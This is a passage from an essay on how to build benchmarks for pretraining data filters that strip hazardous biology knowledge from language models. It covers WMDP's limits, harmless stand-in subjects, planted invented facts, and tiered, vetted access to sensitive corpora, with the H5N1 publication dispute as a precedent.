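A filtering benchmark can tolerate this, because the danger with small models is that they score close to chance. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training their unfiltered model once it had reached 50%, and used the rest of their computing budget on filters. This was sensible, because a filter can lower a score only if the unfiltered model scores above chance. An organiser should first run the unfiltered model at every model size in the contest, and drop the hazardous-knowledge score at any size where that model is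 close to chance.

The organiser of a filtering benchmark needs questions whose answers definitely appear in the pool. Many WMDP questions come from open-access papers that models have probably seen in training, so a model may have memorised an answer without understanding it. To address this, Li and colleagues suggest writing future questions from papers published after a model's training data ends. That would backfire in a filtering benchmark. The pool would contain none of those papers, so no model would have learned from them, whatever its filter had removed.

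Evaluators also need to know why a model got a question wrong. O'Brien and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers. They asked for questions that experts could answer from memory, that other people would find hard, and that anyone could answer with the abstract. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract, which shows that they could follow such questions. If they fail without it, they probably don't know the fact. Without this check, a filter that damaged a model's ability to read scientific prose would look like one that had removed hazardous knowledge.

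Using a language model to write questions is much cheaper than paying experts, but people still have to review the results. If three reviewers each spent five minutes on every question, 1,000 questions would take them a combined 250 hours.

Finally, the organiser needs questions about knowledge that a filter ought to leave alone, and the most informative ones are close to the boundary between harmless and hazardous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tested general ability with MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, and reported high-school and college biology separately from the non-biology subjects. They left out virology and medical genetics because the topics overlapped too much with WMDP's. That was reasonable for their purposes, but the scores can't show whether the filter destroyed harmless knowledge about viruses, where one would expect the most damage.

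A benchmark could fill this gap with questions about vaccination schedules, hospital hygiene or the history of polio, which are safe to publish with their answers. These questions would also reduce the bias against precise filters, because a filter that removed everything about viruses would do badly on them.

### When the review gets old

Other researchers rely on WMDP's review when making their own decisions about safety. O'Brien and colleagues, for instance, were fairly open about their methods partly because they regarded the knowledge that WMDP tests as harmless. They had no obvious need to repeat a review that several specialists had already done, but a mistake in that review would affect every project that relies on it.

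Even a correct review could become outdated as chatbots improve. A precursor is safe to publish because it is hard to get from there to something dangerous, and better chatbots make that easier. But as with a forget corpus, they also reduce what publication adds, because they can supply the answers anyway. Which effect is larger probably depends on the question. A textbook fact becomes less sensitive over time, while a question that draws attention to an obscure technique may become more sensitive, because the reader no longer needs much expertise to follow it up.

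The Hugging Face listing shows about 25,700 downloads of WMDP, so nobody can recall it now. The dataset last changed in April 2024, so any review that altered the questions happened by then. A new review could still be worthwhile, because people writing new questions will use WMDP as a guide to what is acceptable.

Reviewers could take a random sample of 300 of WMDP's 3,668 questions and, in a secure setting with the best AI system available, assess how much closer each question would bring a novice to something the reviewers would refuse to publish. If none of the 300 fails, the organiser can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the whole set would fail (the rule of thumb is 3 ÷ n), though that could still be as many as 36 questions. If several fail, writers should stop treating WMDP as a safe model to copy.

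An organiser with a new question set can plan for this from the beginning by publishing the date of its review and which AI systems the reviewers had, so that anyone who reuses the questions in three years knows what the approval was based on. It can also set a date for the next review, but anyone who kept the earlier version will be able to see which questions were withdrawn. The WMDP team must have dropped at least 489 questions, for example, and anyone with both versions can find them. If an organiser drops questions only because they are sensitive, comparing the versions produces a list of its most sensitive questions. It should remove them in the same update as duplicates and badly written questions, and give no reason for any particular removal.

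## Using harmless subjects and invented facts instead

An organiser could avoid all these worries by testing filters on physics. Participants would remove physics from the pool while keeping neighbouring subjects, such as mathematics. The organiser could publish the labelled documents, removal lists, classifiers, and questions with their answers, so outsiders could see exactly which documents each filter got wrong.

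A physics filter can't find hazardous biology, of course. What might carry over is the filter's design, meaning the procedure for building it from labelled examples. The stand-in is useful only if designs that do well on it also do well on the hazardous subject. (If they do, publishing the winning design also helps a malicious actor build a hazard classifier, though he would still have to find hazardous examples to train it on.)

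### Physics, law and economics

Li and colleagues, who made WMDP, include three tests of this kind in an appendix. They picked subjects from the MMLU exam that were fairly separate from the rest of it and had enough questions to give a usable score. For each subject, they released a forget corpus extracted from openly licensed textbooks. They tried to remove knowledge of each subject from Zephyr-7B with CUT, an unlearning method that preceded RMU.

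| Subject removed | Score on that subject | Related subject | Score on related subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 38.8% → 22.2% | Mathematics | 34.6% → 33.5% |
| Economics | 60.2% → 29.0% | Econometrics | 45.6% → 36.8% |
| Law | 56.7% → 22.9% | Jurisprudence | 71.3% → 32.4% |

The choice of neighbouring subject may explain much of why CUT looks more precise on physics than on law. Jurisprudence is the theory of law, so it is almost part of the subject, whereas mathematics is a separate discipline that physics uses. Zephyr also had little mathematics performance to lose, since its initial score was less than 10 points above the 25% expected from guessing. It lost about a ninth of that margin, compared with 43% in econometrics and 84% in jurisprudence. For a demanding test, the neighbour should be close to the target subject and one on which the unfiltered model scores well above chance.

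These results come from unlearning, so they don't show what a filter would do. But the textbooks and questions are public, and an organiser could reuse them in a filtering benchmark.

### Removing biology or medicine during pretraining

Two later projects removed a harmless subject during pretraining. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained models with 254 million parameters on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. Biology makes up 3.7% of that text. They labeled the articles with Wikipedia's own topic classifier. Their weak filter removed articles on biology. Their strict filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environmental science, because these often contain some biology.

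The models were too small to answer questions like WMDP's, so the team measured loss, which is how badly a model predicts a text. They took high loss on biology articles as a sign that a model knew little biology.

The ranking of the two filters depended on which subjects the team compared with biology. The strict filter did better when the team used general subjects such as history and culture, because it removed more biology. But it also removed medicine, chemistry and the environment, so the weak filter had the better trade-off when the team used those subjects instead. Both filters slightly improved the model at general subjects, because it trained for the same number of steps on data with less biology. An organiser who tested only general knowledge would therefore reward the strict filter despite the related knowledge it removes.

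Shilov and colleagues mainly studied selective gradient masking, an alternative to filtering. The model still trains on the biology articles, but those articles can change only a small reserved part of its parameters, which the developer later sets to zero. At any given level of general ability, the resulting model was worse at biology than either filtered model, though the method used about 5% more compute. Because the method changes the training code, a benchmark with a fixed training recipe would have to exclude it or give it a separate track. Any organiser could still copy the test, which uses public text and labels.

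Rathi and Radford tried to remove medical knowledge from language models while keeping biology. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of educational web pages, and compared a filter that removes whole documents with one that removes single tokens. With the token filter, their largest model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. With the document filter, it did about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/30 of the compute. The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams. On other subjects they did about as well as the unfiltered model, apart from a slight drop in biology with the token filter.

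Rathi and Radford chose medicine because they couldn't afford models large enough to show dangerous abilities, so a stand-in subject can save money as well as reduce risk. But the benchmark still isn't cheap. Their smaller models were too weak for the exams, whether or not the training data was filtered. Even 1.8-billion-parameter models did poorly after training on ordinary web text, so Rathi and Radford switched to educational pages.

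### Planting invented facts

Real subjects don't have clear boundaries. An article about a footballer may describe his knee surgery, and annotators will disagree about whether it counts as medicine. If an organiser instead invents facts and adds them to the pool, the organiser knows exactly which documents contain them.

The best-known invented facts come from *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024), a test for unlearning. The team had GPT-4 write 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors, then trained a model on them. The test is to make the model forget 2, 10 or 20 of these authors while it can still answer questions about the other invented authors, real authors and the world in general.

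Inventing facts that a model can't guess took some care. In a trial run with 50 invented authors, GPT-4 gave most of them birth years in the 1970s, very often 1975, and put words like "tides" and "shadows" in their book titles. A model that had learned the same patterns in pretraining could have guessed some answers. Maini and colleagues fixed this by choosing each author's birthplace, birth year, genre and other details themselves.

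Since the facts appear nowhere else, researchers can also train a reference model that has never seen them. *Leak@k* (2025) notes that such models exist for TOFU and for MUSE, an unlearning test based on news articles and the Harry Potter books, but lists none for WMDP. With a reference model, an organiser can calculate how much of the knowledge a filter removed:

share removed = (U − F) ÷ (U − C),

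where U is the unfiltered model's score on questions about the planted facts, F is the filtered model's score, and C is the score of a clean model that never saw them. If U is 60%, C is 25% and F is 32%, the filter removed 28 ÷ 35, or 80%, of the knowledge. Nobody can do this calculation properly for WMDP, because nobody knows what C is.

*SemEval-2025 Task 4* (Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which teams had to make a model forget some of 393 invented short stories, 405 invented biographies and 589 real biographies from Wikipedia. The invented people have social security numbers that begin with a 9, which no real person's number can. Ramakrishna and colleagues say they invented the stories because a model can learn about real books from other sources. If someone removes the Harry Potter novels, for example, the model may still have learned the plot from Wikipedia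 articles and social media posts.

TOFU and the SemEval contest teach their facts in a short round of training after pretraining, so there is no large pool for a filter to search. *Hubble*, by Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), is closer to what a filtering benchmark needs. They planted book passages, biographies, chats and test questions in pretraining text from DataComp-LM's baseline dataset, then trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on it. They chose at random how many copies of each item to plant, from none to 256. The planted text made up 0.08% of the smaller training set and 0.016% of the larger one. They also trained models without the planted text, and published everything.

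Wei and colleagues found that how well a model memorises an item depends on how often the item appears relative to the size of the training set, and that models can forget text that appears only early in training. Organisers can therefore control how much a model learns by planting more or fewer copies of an item, as long as they spread the copies throughout training.

Planted facts make a poor test of filters if they are only about people. If the organiser tells participants which 200 invented authors to remove, a list of their names is a nearly perfect filter. If it doesn't, participants have no way to tell an invented author from a real one. Neither task is much like distinguishing worrying virology from routine virology.

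It would be better to invent a whole field, such as a craft with its own techniques, vocabulary, textbooks and online arguments, along with a related craft that the model should still know. Participants could practise on one published craft, and the organiser could generate a new one for final scoring so that nobody could win by memorising the list of planted documents. I expect this would take more work than TOFU, since someone has to make the field consistent.

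### What has to match

A stand-in can mislead if it differs from hazardous knowledge in ways that favour the wrong filter. Four properties matter most, and every existing stand-in fails to match hazardous knowledge on at least one.

| Stand-in | Rarity | Entanglement with useful neighbours | Styles and languages | Can a model infer it from permitted text? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics, law and economics | Too common | Too weak for physics, strong for law | Textbooks in English | Partly |
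| Biology in Wikipedia | Too common | Fairly realistic | One style, in English | Partly |
| Medicine in FineWeb-Edu | Too common | Fairly realistic | Several styles, in English | Partly |
| TOFU's authors | Unrealistic, because the model studies them separately | Very weak | Questions and answers in English | No |
| SemEval's stories and biographies | Unrealistic, for the same reason | Very weak | Two styles, in English | Only the real biographies |
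| *Hubble*'s planted text | The organiser can set it | Very weak | Several styles, in English | Mostly not |

Which filter is better can depend on how rare the target subject is. Suppose a pool has 100 million documents. A broad filter catches 95% of the target documents and wrongly removes 1% of the others, while a narrow one catches 80% and wrongly removes 0.1%. If 4% of the pool is on the target subject, the narrow filter misses 800,000 documents, which is plenty for a model to learn from, and the broad filter misses only 200,000. If 0.1% of the pool is on the subject, the narrow filter misses 20,000, which may be too few to teach the model much, and it keeps about 900,000 harmless documents that the broad filter would delete.

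The hazardous case is probably closer to the second example. O'Brien and colleagues' figures imply that roughly 0.9% of their pool (about 11% of what their blocklist flagged) contained the knowledge they wanted to remove, and truly hazardous text must be rarer. Shilov and colleagues concede that biology's share of their training text is probably higher than a real hazard's would be.

Benchmarks built on invented facts can favour crude filters, because those facts are only weakly entangled with useful knowledge. Deleting every page about an invented author removes nothing a model needs, but hazardous virology shares its vocabulary, and often its papers, with vaccine research. A filter that deletes too much would therefore not be penalised on the benchmark, but would remove useful vaccine research when applied to virology.

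If stand-in documents share one style, a filter can score well by recognising that style. Style can also distort measurements of what a model has learned. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026), which trained 800-million-parameter models on papers about virology and three other dual-use subjects, warns that a lower loss on such papers may partly reflect familiarity with their citations and section headings. A filter built from English examples may also miss the same knowledge in French, and a model may learn it from a small amount of missed text. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model, picked up some basic French from phrases scattered through English documents.

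The hardest property of hazardous knowledge to imitate is that a model may be able to infer it from other knowledge. No model can work out an invented person's phone number, so a filter that removes every copy of the number removes the knowledge. But a capable model might reconstruct part of a hazardous procedure from ordinary microbiology, and larger models would presumably be better at this. A benchmark built on arbitrary facts would therefore make filtering look more effective than it is.

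The labels for the harmless subject may also need to match the quality of those for the hazardous one. When Rathi and Radford trained classifiers on labels from a deliberately weak model, the token classifiers became more accurate than their labels, but the document classifiers did not. A document filter that performs well on medicine, where good labels are easy to get, might do worse on a hazardous subject where they are scarce.

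A narrower real subject could fit better than any subject in the table. Winemaking, for example, is much rarer than medicine and depends on ordinary microbiology and chemistry. People write about it in many languages, in research papers, manuals and forums. A model could also infer some of it from general chemistry. The organiser would have to write its own questions and check that an unfiltered model could answer them.

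### Do results carry over?

In tests on three subjects, filtering was harder to undo than safeguards added after pretraining. Rathi and Radford found that undoing their document filter for medicine took 1.5 times as much retraining as undoing RMU, an unlearning method, and undoing their best token filter took 13 times as much. In Shilov and colleagues' biology test, a model treated with RMU recovered after 13 million tokens of retraining, compared with 85 million for the weak filter and 92 million for the strict one. O'Brien and colleagues found the same pattern using WMDP's hazardous proxy material. A harmless stand-in would have correctly shown that filtering is harder to undo than unlearning, but not by how much.

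Selective gradient masking also has some evidence behind it. *Gradient Routing* (2024) tested the method's predecessor on virology in a 0.7-billion-parameter model. After brief retraining on virology text, the model's loss was still up by 0.182 on WMDP's biology papers, but by only 0.032 on ordinary web pages. This shows that the general approach can work on a subject close to the hazard, but a benchmark has to rank methods that are much more alike.

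Research on unlearning gives reasons to doubt that results on harmless subjects or invented facts will hold for hazardous ones. *UnlearningSoup* (2026) found that starting from settings that worked on TOFU sped up the search for good settings on WMDP, although a new search was still necessary. *From Domains to Instances* (2026) tested a way of generating text for a model to forget. The generated text did best on Harry Potter and biosecurity, but worse than WMDP's official corpus on cybersecurity. Rankings may not even be stable on a single subject. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) sorted unlearning methods by the kind of damage they did to four models on WMDP, and only two methods fell into the same class every time.

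No published study seems to have ranked the same pretraining filters on a stand-in subject and on a sealed hazardous test, meaning one that the organiser keeps private. An organiser could run that experiment as follows:

1. Choose about ten filter designs, including blocklists, document classifiers and token classifiers.
2. Build each design twice, once for the stand-in and once for the hazardous subject, with the same number of labelled examples and the same budget.
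3. Set the thresholds by the same rule for every design, such as removing twice as much text as the subject is thought to occupy.
4. Train a model on each filtered pool, and one on the unfiltered pool.
5. Rank the designs on each subject by how much knowledge they removed and how much of the neighbouring knowledge they kept, using a formula fixed in advance.

The formula can decide the winner. In the SemEval contest, the team that came second with the larger model had the highest score among the top five for forgetting the documents. It lost because an attack could still reveal which documents the model had trained on. That team argues in *ZJUKLAB at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025) that the contest's main measures are not enough to show whether unlearning has succeeded.

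To compare the two rankings, the organiser can use Spearman's rank correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² ÷ (n × (n² − 1)),

where n is the number of designs and d is the difference between a design's two ranks. It is 1 if the rankings are identical, around 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Suppose five designs rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on winemaking and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on the hazardous test. Then Σd² is 4 and ρ is 0.8. That sounds high, but random orderings of five designs would do at least as well about 7% of the time. With ten designs, a correlation of 0.8 would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

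Noise will lower the correlation between the stand-in and hazardous rankings even if the stand-in is perfect. To estimate how much, the organiser should train a few of the models twice and compare the hazardous rankings from the two runs. If those correlate at only 0.7, a stand-in that reaches 0.65 is doing about as well as any could. The organiser should also rank the designs on WMDP's public questions, because if those predict the sealed test better than the stand-in does, the stand-in's only advantage is its safety.

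The half of the experiment that tests hazardous knowledge would need a lot of compute, because small models can't answer the questions. Eleven runs at DataComp-LM's largest size would take about 80,000 chip-hours. The half that tests harmless stand-ins could use smaller models, which would also show whether results from a public contest with small models predict those from a private contest with large ones.

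A pilot study on unlearning would cost far less. *K-Bench* (2026) reports that a toolkit called OpenUnlearning runs 13 unlearning algorithms on TOFU, MUSE and WMDP, so someone could compare how the algorithms rank on each benchmark without any pretraining. TOFU's own measure of forgetting should be used with care, since *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) found that it improves for most methods in a way that can mislead. The pilot would provide little direct evidence about filters, but if even unlearning methods ranked differently on invented authors than on hazardous biology, an organiser would have less reason to trust a contest based on invented authors.

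A stand-in can be useful even if its results don't correlate perfectly with those of the sealed test. Suppose the design that wins on winemaking comes third on the sealed test. If it leaves the model with only one point more hazardous knowledge than the best design does, developers lose very little by adopting it. If the gap is ten points, the organiser should use the stand-in to eliminate weak designs and the sealed test to choose the winner.

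## Giving vetted researchers access to the sensitive material

Even if the organiser keeps its hazardous test private, a few outsiders may need to see some of the sensitive material. An entrant may want expert labels to train a filter on, and a sceptic may want to check whether the labels are right. A restricted-access track lets these people see the material under set conditions. Its safety depends mostly on how the organiser chooses the people and what they can take away.

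### Registration is not vetting

People can request WMDP's biology forget corpus through a Google form run by SecureBio. They give a name, an email address, their institutional affiliations and a list of collaborators who may also have access. Someone with no affiliation can type "N/A". Applicants agree not to pass the corpus to anyone else without permission, and are asked to send an email if it has not arrived within 24 hours.

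SecureBio's staff may look applicants up before replying, but a day is little time to check who someone is and what they plan to do. An applicant who typed "N/A" has also given them little information to check. The form may deter people who don't want to give their names, but it would not stop someone willing to lie and use a free email account.

CAIS also lists the corpus in its collection on Hugging Face, where dataset owners can require registration. The corpus has 565 downloads there, though some may be repeats or automated. If each came from a different applicant, and real vetting took two hours per person, the checks would take 1,130 hours, or more than six months of full-time work. This workload may be why organisers only ask applicants to fill in a form.

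ImmPort, an American database of immunology studies, uses both approaches. Any registered user can open most of its studies. For studies with sensitive data about individuals, researchers must prove their identity and sign a data use agreement. Federal employees then review each request before anyone downloads the data.

### Sorting the material

Requiring vetting for every item would waste effort and drive entrants away, so the organiser has to decide which items need it. Bloomfield and colleagues sort data on viruses into five tiers, called Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs), according to what an AI model could learn from the data. Each tier adds controls to those of the tier below.

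| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Who gets access | Main technical controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not covered below | Anyone | Optional monitoring |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes | People with managed access | Access logs, download limits, alerts for unusual use |
| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics cross between species, persist in the environment or escape detection | People with an accredited identity | Hardware keys, watermarks, alerts that cover several institutions |
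| BDL-3 | How viruses likely to infect humans spread, cause disease, or resist immunity and treatment | People with an approved use | A secure workspace, decoy records, checks on typing patterns |
| BDL-4 | What makes variants of potential pandemic viruses worse than the natural strains | People who pass a screening in advance | Facial recognition, stricter records of where data came from |

A watermark is a hidden identifier that helps trace a leaked copy. A decoy is an invented record that no legitimate project should need, so the system raises an alarm if someone opens it. In a secure workspace, researchers run their code where the data is stored, and staff check whatever leaves. OpenSAFELY, which handles health records in England, works this way.

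The tiers are based on the assumption that a model's dangerous abilities come from closely related data. In support, Bloomfield and colleagues note that the protein model ESM3 did worse on virus-related tests when its developers left viral proteins out of its training data. But they admit that some models predict how well a virus will do from genetic sequences alone, without the laboratory measurements that fill the upper tiers. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) is more sceptical, arguing that nobody can identify in advance the few data points whose removal would prevent risky predictions while sparing useful ones. Text may be easier to sort, since O'Brien and colleagues' narrowest filter was quite effective while removing few documents.

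An organiser can classify texts by what a model would learn from them, as Bloomfield and colleagues do with laboratory data. Most biology would be at BDL-0, general virology at BDL-1, and papers on how human viruses spread at BDL-3 or above. But the papers are already public, and the organiser controls only their selection and labelling, so it should classify the forget corpus as a whole. The corpus may belong at a higher level than a typical document in it.

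The levels cover only viruses, so a manual on breaking into computers would default to BDL-0. The organiser therefore needs its own criteria for chemistry and cybersecurity.

Test questions don't fit the levels well either. A few hundred questions are too little text to teach a model much, so they would get a low level even if a person could learn a lot from them. The organiser should rate questions by what a human reader could learn from them.

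Bloomfield and colleagues criticise American research rules for making scientists judge what someone could have "reasonably anticipated", but they use the same phrase in their own criteria for BDL-1 to BDL-4. They want an expert board to turn the criteria into objective rules. A benchmark has no such board, and a few worked examples at each level would probably help its labellers more than a longer definition.

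### Deciding who qualifies

The organiser also needs a rule for who may have each item. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) proposes one for AI models that make predictions or designs in biology. The report, published by the American non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), draws on case studies, interviews and a workshop, so it reflects expert opinion and not evidence about which checks stop misuse.

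| Risk level | Example | Who may download the model | Who may use it through a hosted service |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | A model that predicts whether proteins interact | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | A general model of genetic or protein sequences, untested in the laboratory | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | A model that designs variants of a virus common in gene therapy | Legitimate users with a reason | Identifiable, legitimate users |
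| 4, high | A model trained on genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new laboratory data | Legitimate users with a specific project | Legitimate users with a reason |

A hosted service lets people send requests to a model without getting a copy of it. The host can monitor the requests and refuse suspicious ones, so Carter and Butchello would vet the service's users one level less strictly than people who download the model.

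They suggest progressively stricter checks:

- To establish that someone is identifiable and legitimate, the organiser checks an email address or phone number and looks for a link to a relevant institution or group. A reasonable explanation can serve instead of an institutional address.
- To establish a reason, staff call the applicant or inspect a government identity document, then look for publications, conference talks or an employer with a relevant mission. Applicants also complete a course on preventing misuse, if one exists.
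- To establish a specific project, staff check grant papers or the institution's oversight, and contact someone else there who knows the plans.

Companies that synthesize DNA are stricter still when an order resembles a pathogen or toxin, and often ask for a biosafety officer's signed approval. By comparison, the WMDP form doesn't meet even the level 2 standard, because applicants don't have to give an affiliation.

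Carter and Butchello raise a tool's risk level if its developers used new laboratory data or if it works across many organisms. For a text corpus, the equivalents would be unpublished expert knowledge and coverage of many pathogens. A corpus of published papers selected by experts would probably be level 2 or 3, and a set of questions that reviewers judged too dangerous to publish would probably be level 4.

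Looser requirements for hosted access are harder to justify for text than for models, because someone can use a hosted model without obtaining it but can't read a passage without learning what it says. The organiser can partly solve this by setting different limits for programs and people. An entrant's program must read all 24,453 papers to train a filter, but the entrant may need to read only a few dozen, perhaps to find out why the filter got them wrong. A workspace that let programs read everything but let each person open only 20 documents a day would therefore suit most entrants, while anyone trying to read the whole corpus would need more than three years.

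That kind of solution doesn't work for test questions when a reviewer is checking their quality, because the reviewer has to read them. The organiser should apply the download column to that reviewer even if the questions stay in the workspace.

*Tiered Access to Research Data for Secondary Analysis* (Marcotte, Rush and Ogden-Schuette, 2023) describes seven tiers of access to research data. For a benchmark with half a dozen sensitive items, three could be enough: open release, download by identified people, and a workspace for approved projects.

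The organiser also has to choose between vetting people and vetting each request. The National Academies compare two programmes of the American National Institutes of Health (NIH). For dbGaP, a genetic database, a committee reviews every request, including repeat requests from the same investigator. For All of Us, a large health study, researchers can start new studies without another review once their institution has signed a contract and they have passed an exam. They must post a public description of each study.

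The passport approach suits a contest because entrants run many experiments on the same material. For level 4 questions, a separate review of each project is worth the extra work.

### Terms, logs and a plan for leaks

An access agreement should name everyone who may use the material, describe the permitted use and set a date for deletion. For tools at levels 3 and 4, Carter and Butchello would forbid any further sharing, and they suggest a real signature instead of a click. The University of Bristol requires the applicant's employer to sign as well before releasing its most sensitive research data (*Accessing research data held in the repository*). The employer's signature is sensible because an employer can discipline someone who breaks the terms, which an organiser usually can't do.

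The agreement also has to cover what people make from the material. Under the NIHR BioResource's *Data Access Application* (2023), researchers may not copy data without a committee's written permission, but they may download aggregate results that contain no personal data. Bloomfield and colleagues would stop people from removing the raw weights of models trained on high-hazard data, and All of Us does not allow any trained model to leave its workspace.

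Keeping the trained filter inside the workspace would be awkward for a filtering benchmark, because the filter is the entrant's main product. The organiser could bring the pool into the workspace and run the filter there, but it would have to pay for the computing. Entrants could still publish the filter's design and scores.

Access logs help only if someone reads them. A program that goes through the whole corpus once is normal, but the organiser should call a person who opens hundreds of documents late at night, a week before leaving their job. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that few institutions know what normal use looks like, so the organiser should expect false alarms. Some of their other controls don't suit a contest. For example, recognising people by how they type takes months of data on each user, and the contest may be over by then.

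If the organiser allows downloads, it can give each recipient a slightly different copy. Suppose it mixes 40 harmless marker documents into the forget corpus and gives each of 50 recipients a different random half of them. A leak of half the corpus would contain about ten of the leaker's markers, and the chance that any of the other 49 copies has all ten is about 1%. This would catch a careless recipient more reliably than a cunning one, since two recipients who compared copies could find and delete many of the markers.

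The organiser should decide how to respond to a leak before one happens, partly because people would learn from a public announcement that there is something worth looking for. It can privately warn the other recipients and the developers whose filtered models would become less safe if the corpus spread. Future models may train on leaked questions, so the organiser should also retire those questions and keep a reserve set to replace them.

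### How likely is a leak?

If each of n recipients has the same chance p of leaking the material in a year, and the leaks are independent, then

P(at least one leak) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With 50 recipients and a 1% chance for each, this is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%.

| Recipients | One year at 1% each | Five years at 1% each | One year at 0.1% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 39% | 1% |
| 50 | 39% | 92% | 5% |
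| 200 | 87% | Over 99% | 18% |

The 200 people in the last row could be 50 approved applicants who each share their copy with three collaborators. An organiser that vets only the applicants may not realise how many people have access.

The 1% is a guess, and the risk varies between recipients. Suppose 49 recipients each have a 0.5% chance of leaking the material and the fiftieth, who keeps everything on a shared laptop, has a 25% chance. The chance of at least one leak is then about 41%, and refusing that one applicant cuts it to 22%. Proof of identity would not have revealed the shared laptop, so the organiser should find out how applicants will store the material, as well as who they are and why they want it.

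The earlier invented example assumed that restricted sharing would cause only a twentieth of the harm of open publication, which looks optimistic if 50 people have downloaded the corpus. If each person's copy has a 1% chance of leaking per year, the first leak would come after about two years on average. If any leak put the corpus on the open web, it would be public for roughly 80% of a decade. Restricted sharing would then prevent only about 0.0004 more attacks than it caused, compared with 0.0005 for open publication.

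Most leaks would probably be less serious than that, such as a copy sent to one unauthorised colleague. If only one leak in ten made the corpus public, it would be public for about 21% of the decade and the figure would rise to 0.0013. Reducing the harm to a twentieth would require the whole group's chance of a public leak to be about 1% a year. A workspace, or ten recipients instead of 50, could plausibly achieve this, but a download form with hundreds of users almost certainly could not.

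### The H5N1 papers

In 2011 the American government tried to arrange restricted access for two papers about H5N1 bird flu. Teams led by Ron Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka had altered the virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which often stand in for people in flu research. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an expert committee advising the government, recommended publishing the conclusions without the details needed to repeat the work. According to NSABB's *Attributes of Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza H5N1 Research* (2012), this recommendation was unprecedented. The editors of *Science* and *Nature* agreed to consider it only if there was a way to give the full details to the flu researchers and health officials who needed them.

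The government began looking for a way to give vetted researchers access to the sensitive material, but when the board met again in March 2012, officials reported that they still had not found one. The board then unanimously recommended publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full and voted 12 to 6 in favour of publishing Fouchier's after further changes.

The official reasons were mostly scientific. In NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the majority concluded that the revised papers did not appear to enable near-term misuse. New evidence suggested that knowing the mutations could improve surveillance, and the board feared that redaction would damage international cooperation. The six dissenters thought that Fouchier's paper could be misused directly and soon. Both groups saw a critical need for a way to share sensitive findings with selected people, and the majority acknowledged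 that many of the difficulties were legal.

Press reports give export law a larger role in the board's reversal. CTV News reported that withholding information for security reasons triggers export-control laws, which would have made it impossible to share the redacted data. After the March meeting, one board member said the board would have preferred to stick with redaction. CIDRAP News' *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript* mentions both American and Dutch export rules as obstacles. In Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*, the molecular biologist Richard Ebright describes the reversal as a practical decision.

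It is hard to know how much the law mattered, because the board also had new scientific evidence and a classified briefing. But the redaction plan also required a way to give vetted researchers the redacted material, and none existed.

A benchmark organiser could face the same problem. Carter and Butchello note that export controls can apply to databases that people share across borders but do not make public. Posting a set of questions for everyone may therefore be legally simpler than sending it to six vetted researchers abroad. The published papers in a forget corpus are less likely to raise this problem than unpublished questions or expert notes. A workspace does not necessarily solve it, because letting someone abroad view controlled information may itself count as an export. The organiser needs legal advice before it invites foreign entrants, and ideally before it pays anyone to write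 the questions.

### Tiered release through IBBIS

A more recent study, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025), set up its access scheme before publication. It found that AI-redesigned versions of harmful proteins could escape the software that DNA-synthesis companies use to detect dangerous orders. The researchers worked confidentially with companies and biosecurity organisations on a fix, and published only once the fix was in wide use.

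The team still had data and code that other researchers would need to check the work. Microsoft's chief scientific officer says in *When AI Meets Biology* that some of the people they consulted wanted full transparency while others urged restraint. The team gave the material to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit, which sorts it into tiers ranging from low-risk summaries to critical software. Applicants state their identity, affiliation and intended use, and an expert committee reviews each request. Successful applicants sign an agreement that includes non-disclosure terms. *Science* accepted the arrangement, which Microsoft believes is a first for a leading journal.

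The agreement allows IBBIS to declassify material when the risk subsides, and it provides for another organisation to take over if IBBIS closes. A benchmark organiser could copy both provisions. The team also gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for the work indefinitely. Academic benchmarks often depend on one grant and a few students, and someone has to answer access requests after the students graduate.

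The scheme is expensive, though. In one of Carter and Butchello's case studies, an unnamed organisation with material closely resembling this study's expected to spend staff time on every applicant and worried about legal fees and export controls. The scheme is also too new for anyone to know how well its reviewers judge applicants or whether recipients keep the material secure.

### Objections and replies

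Restricted access tends to favour established researchers at rich institutions. FaceBase, a data repository, does not accept postdocs or graduate students as independent collaborators on its controlled data, though they can use the data under an approved investigator. Databrary's *Institutions* requires an ethics board with standards equivalent to American ones. OpenAI limits a special access programme for life scientists to select institutions that have service agreements with it.

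Carter and Butchello recognise the problem, particularly for researchers in the Global South. Their interviewees want flexible criteria, and they want a person rather than an automated check to decide. Free computing in a workspace would also help, since a forget corpus is of little use to someone who can't afford to train on it. An organiser could also let two known researchers vouch for an applicant whose university is unfamiliar. Even with these measures, a student who needs a supervisor's signature still depends on the supervisor's cooperation, and flexible rules make it easier for a plausible liar to get access.

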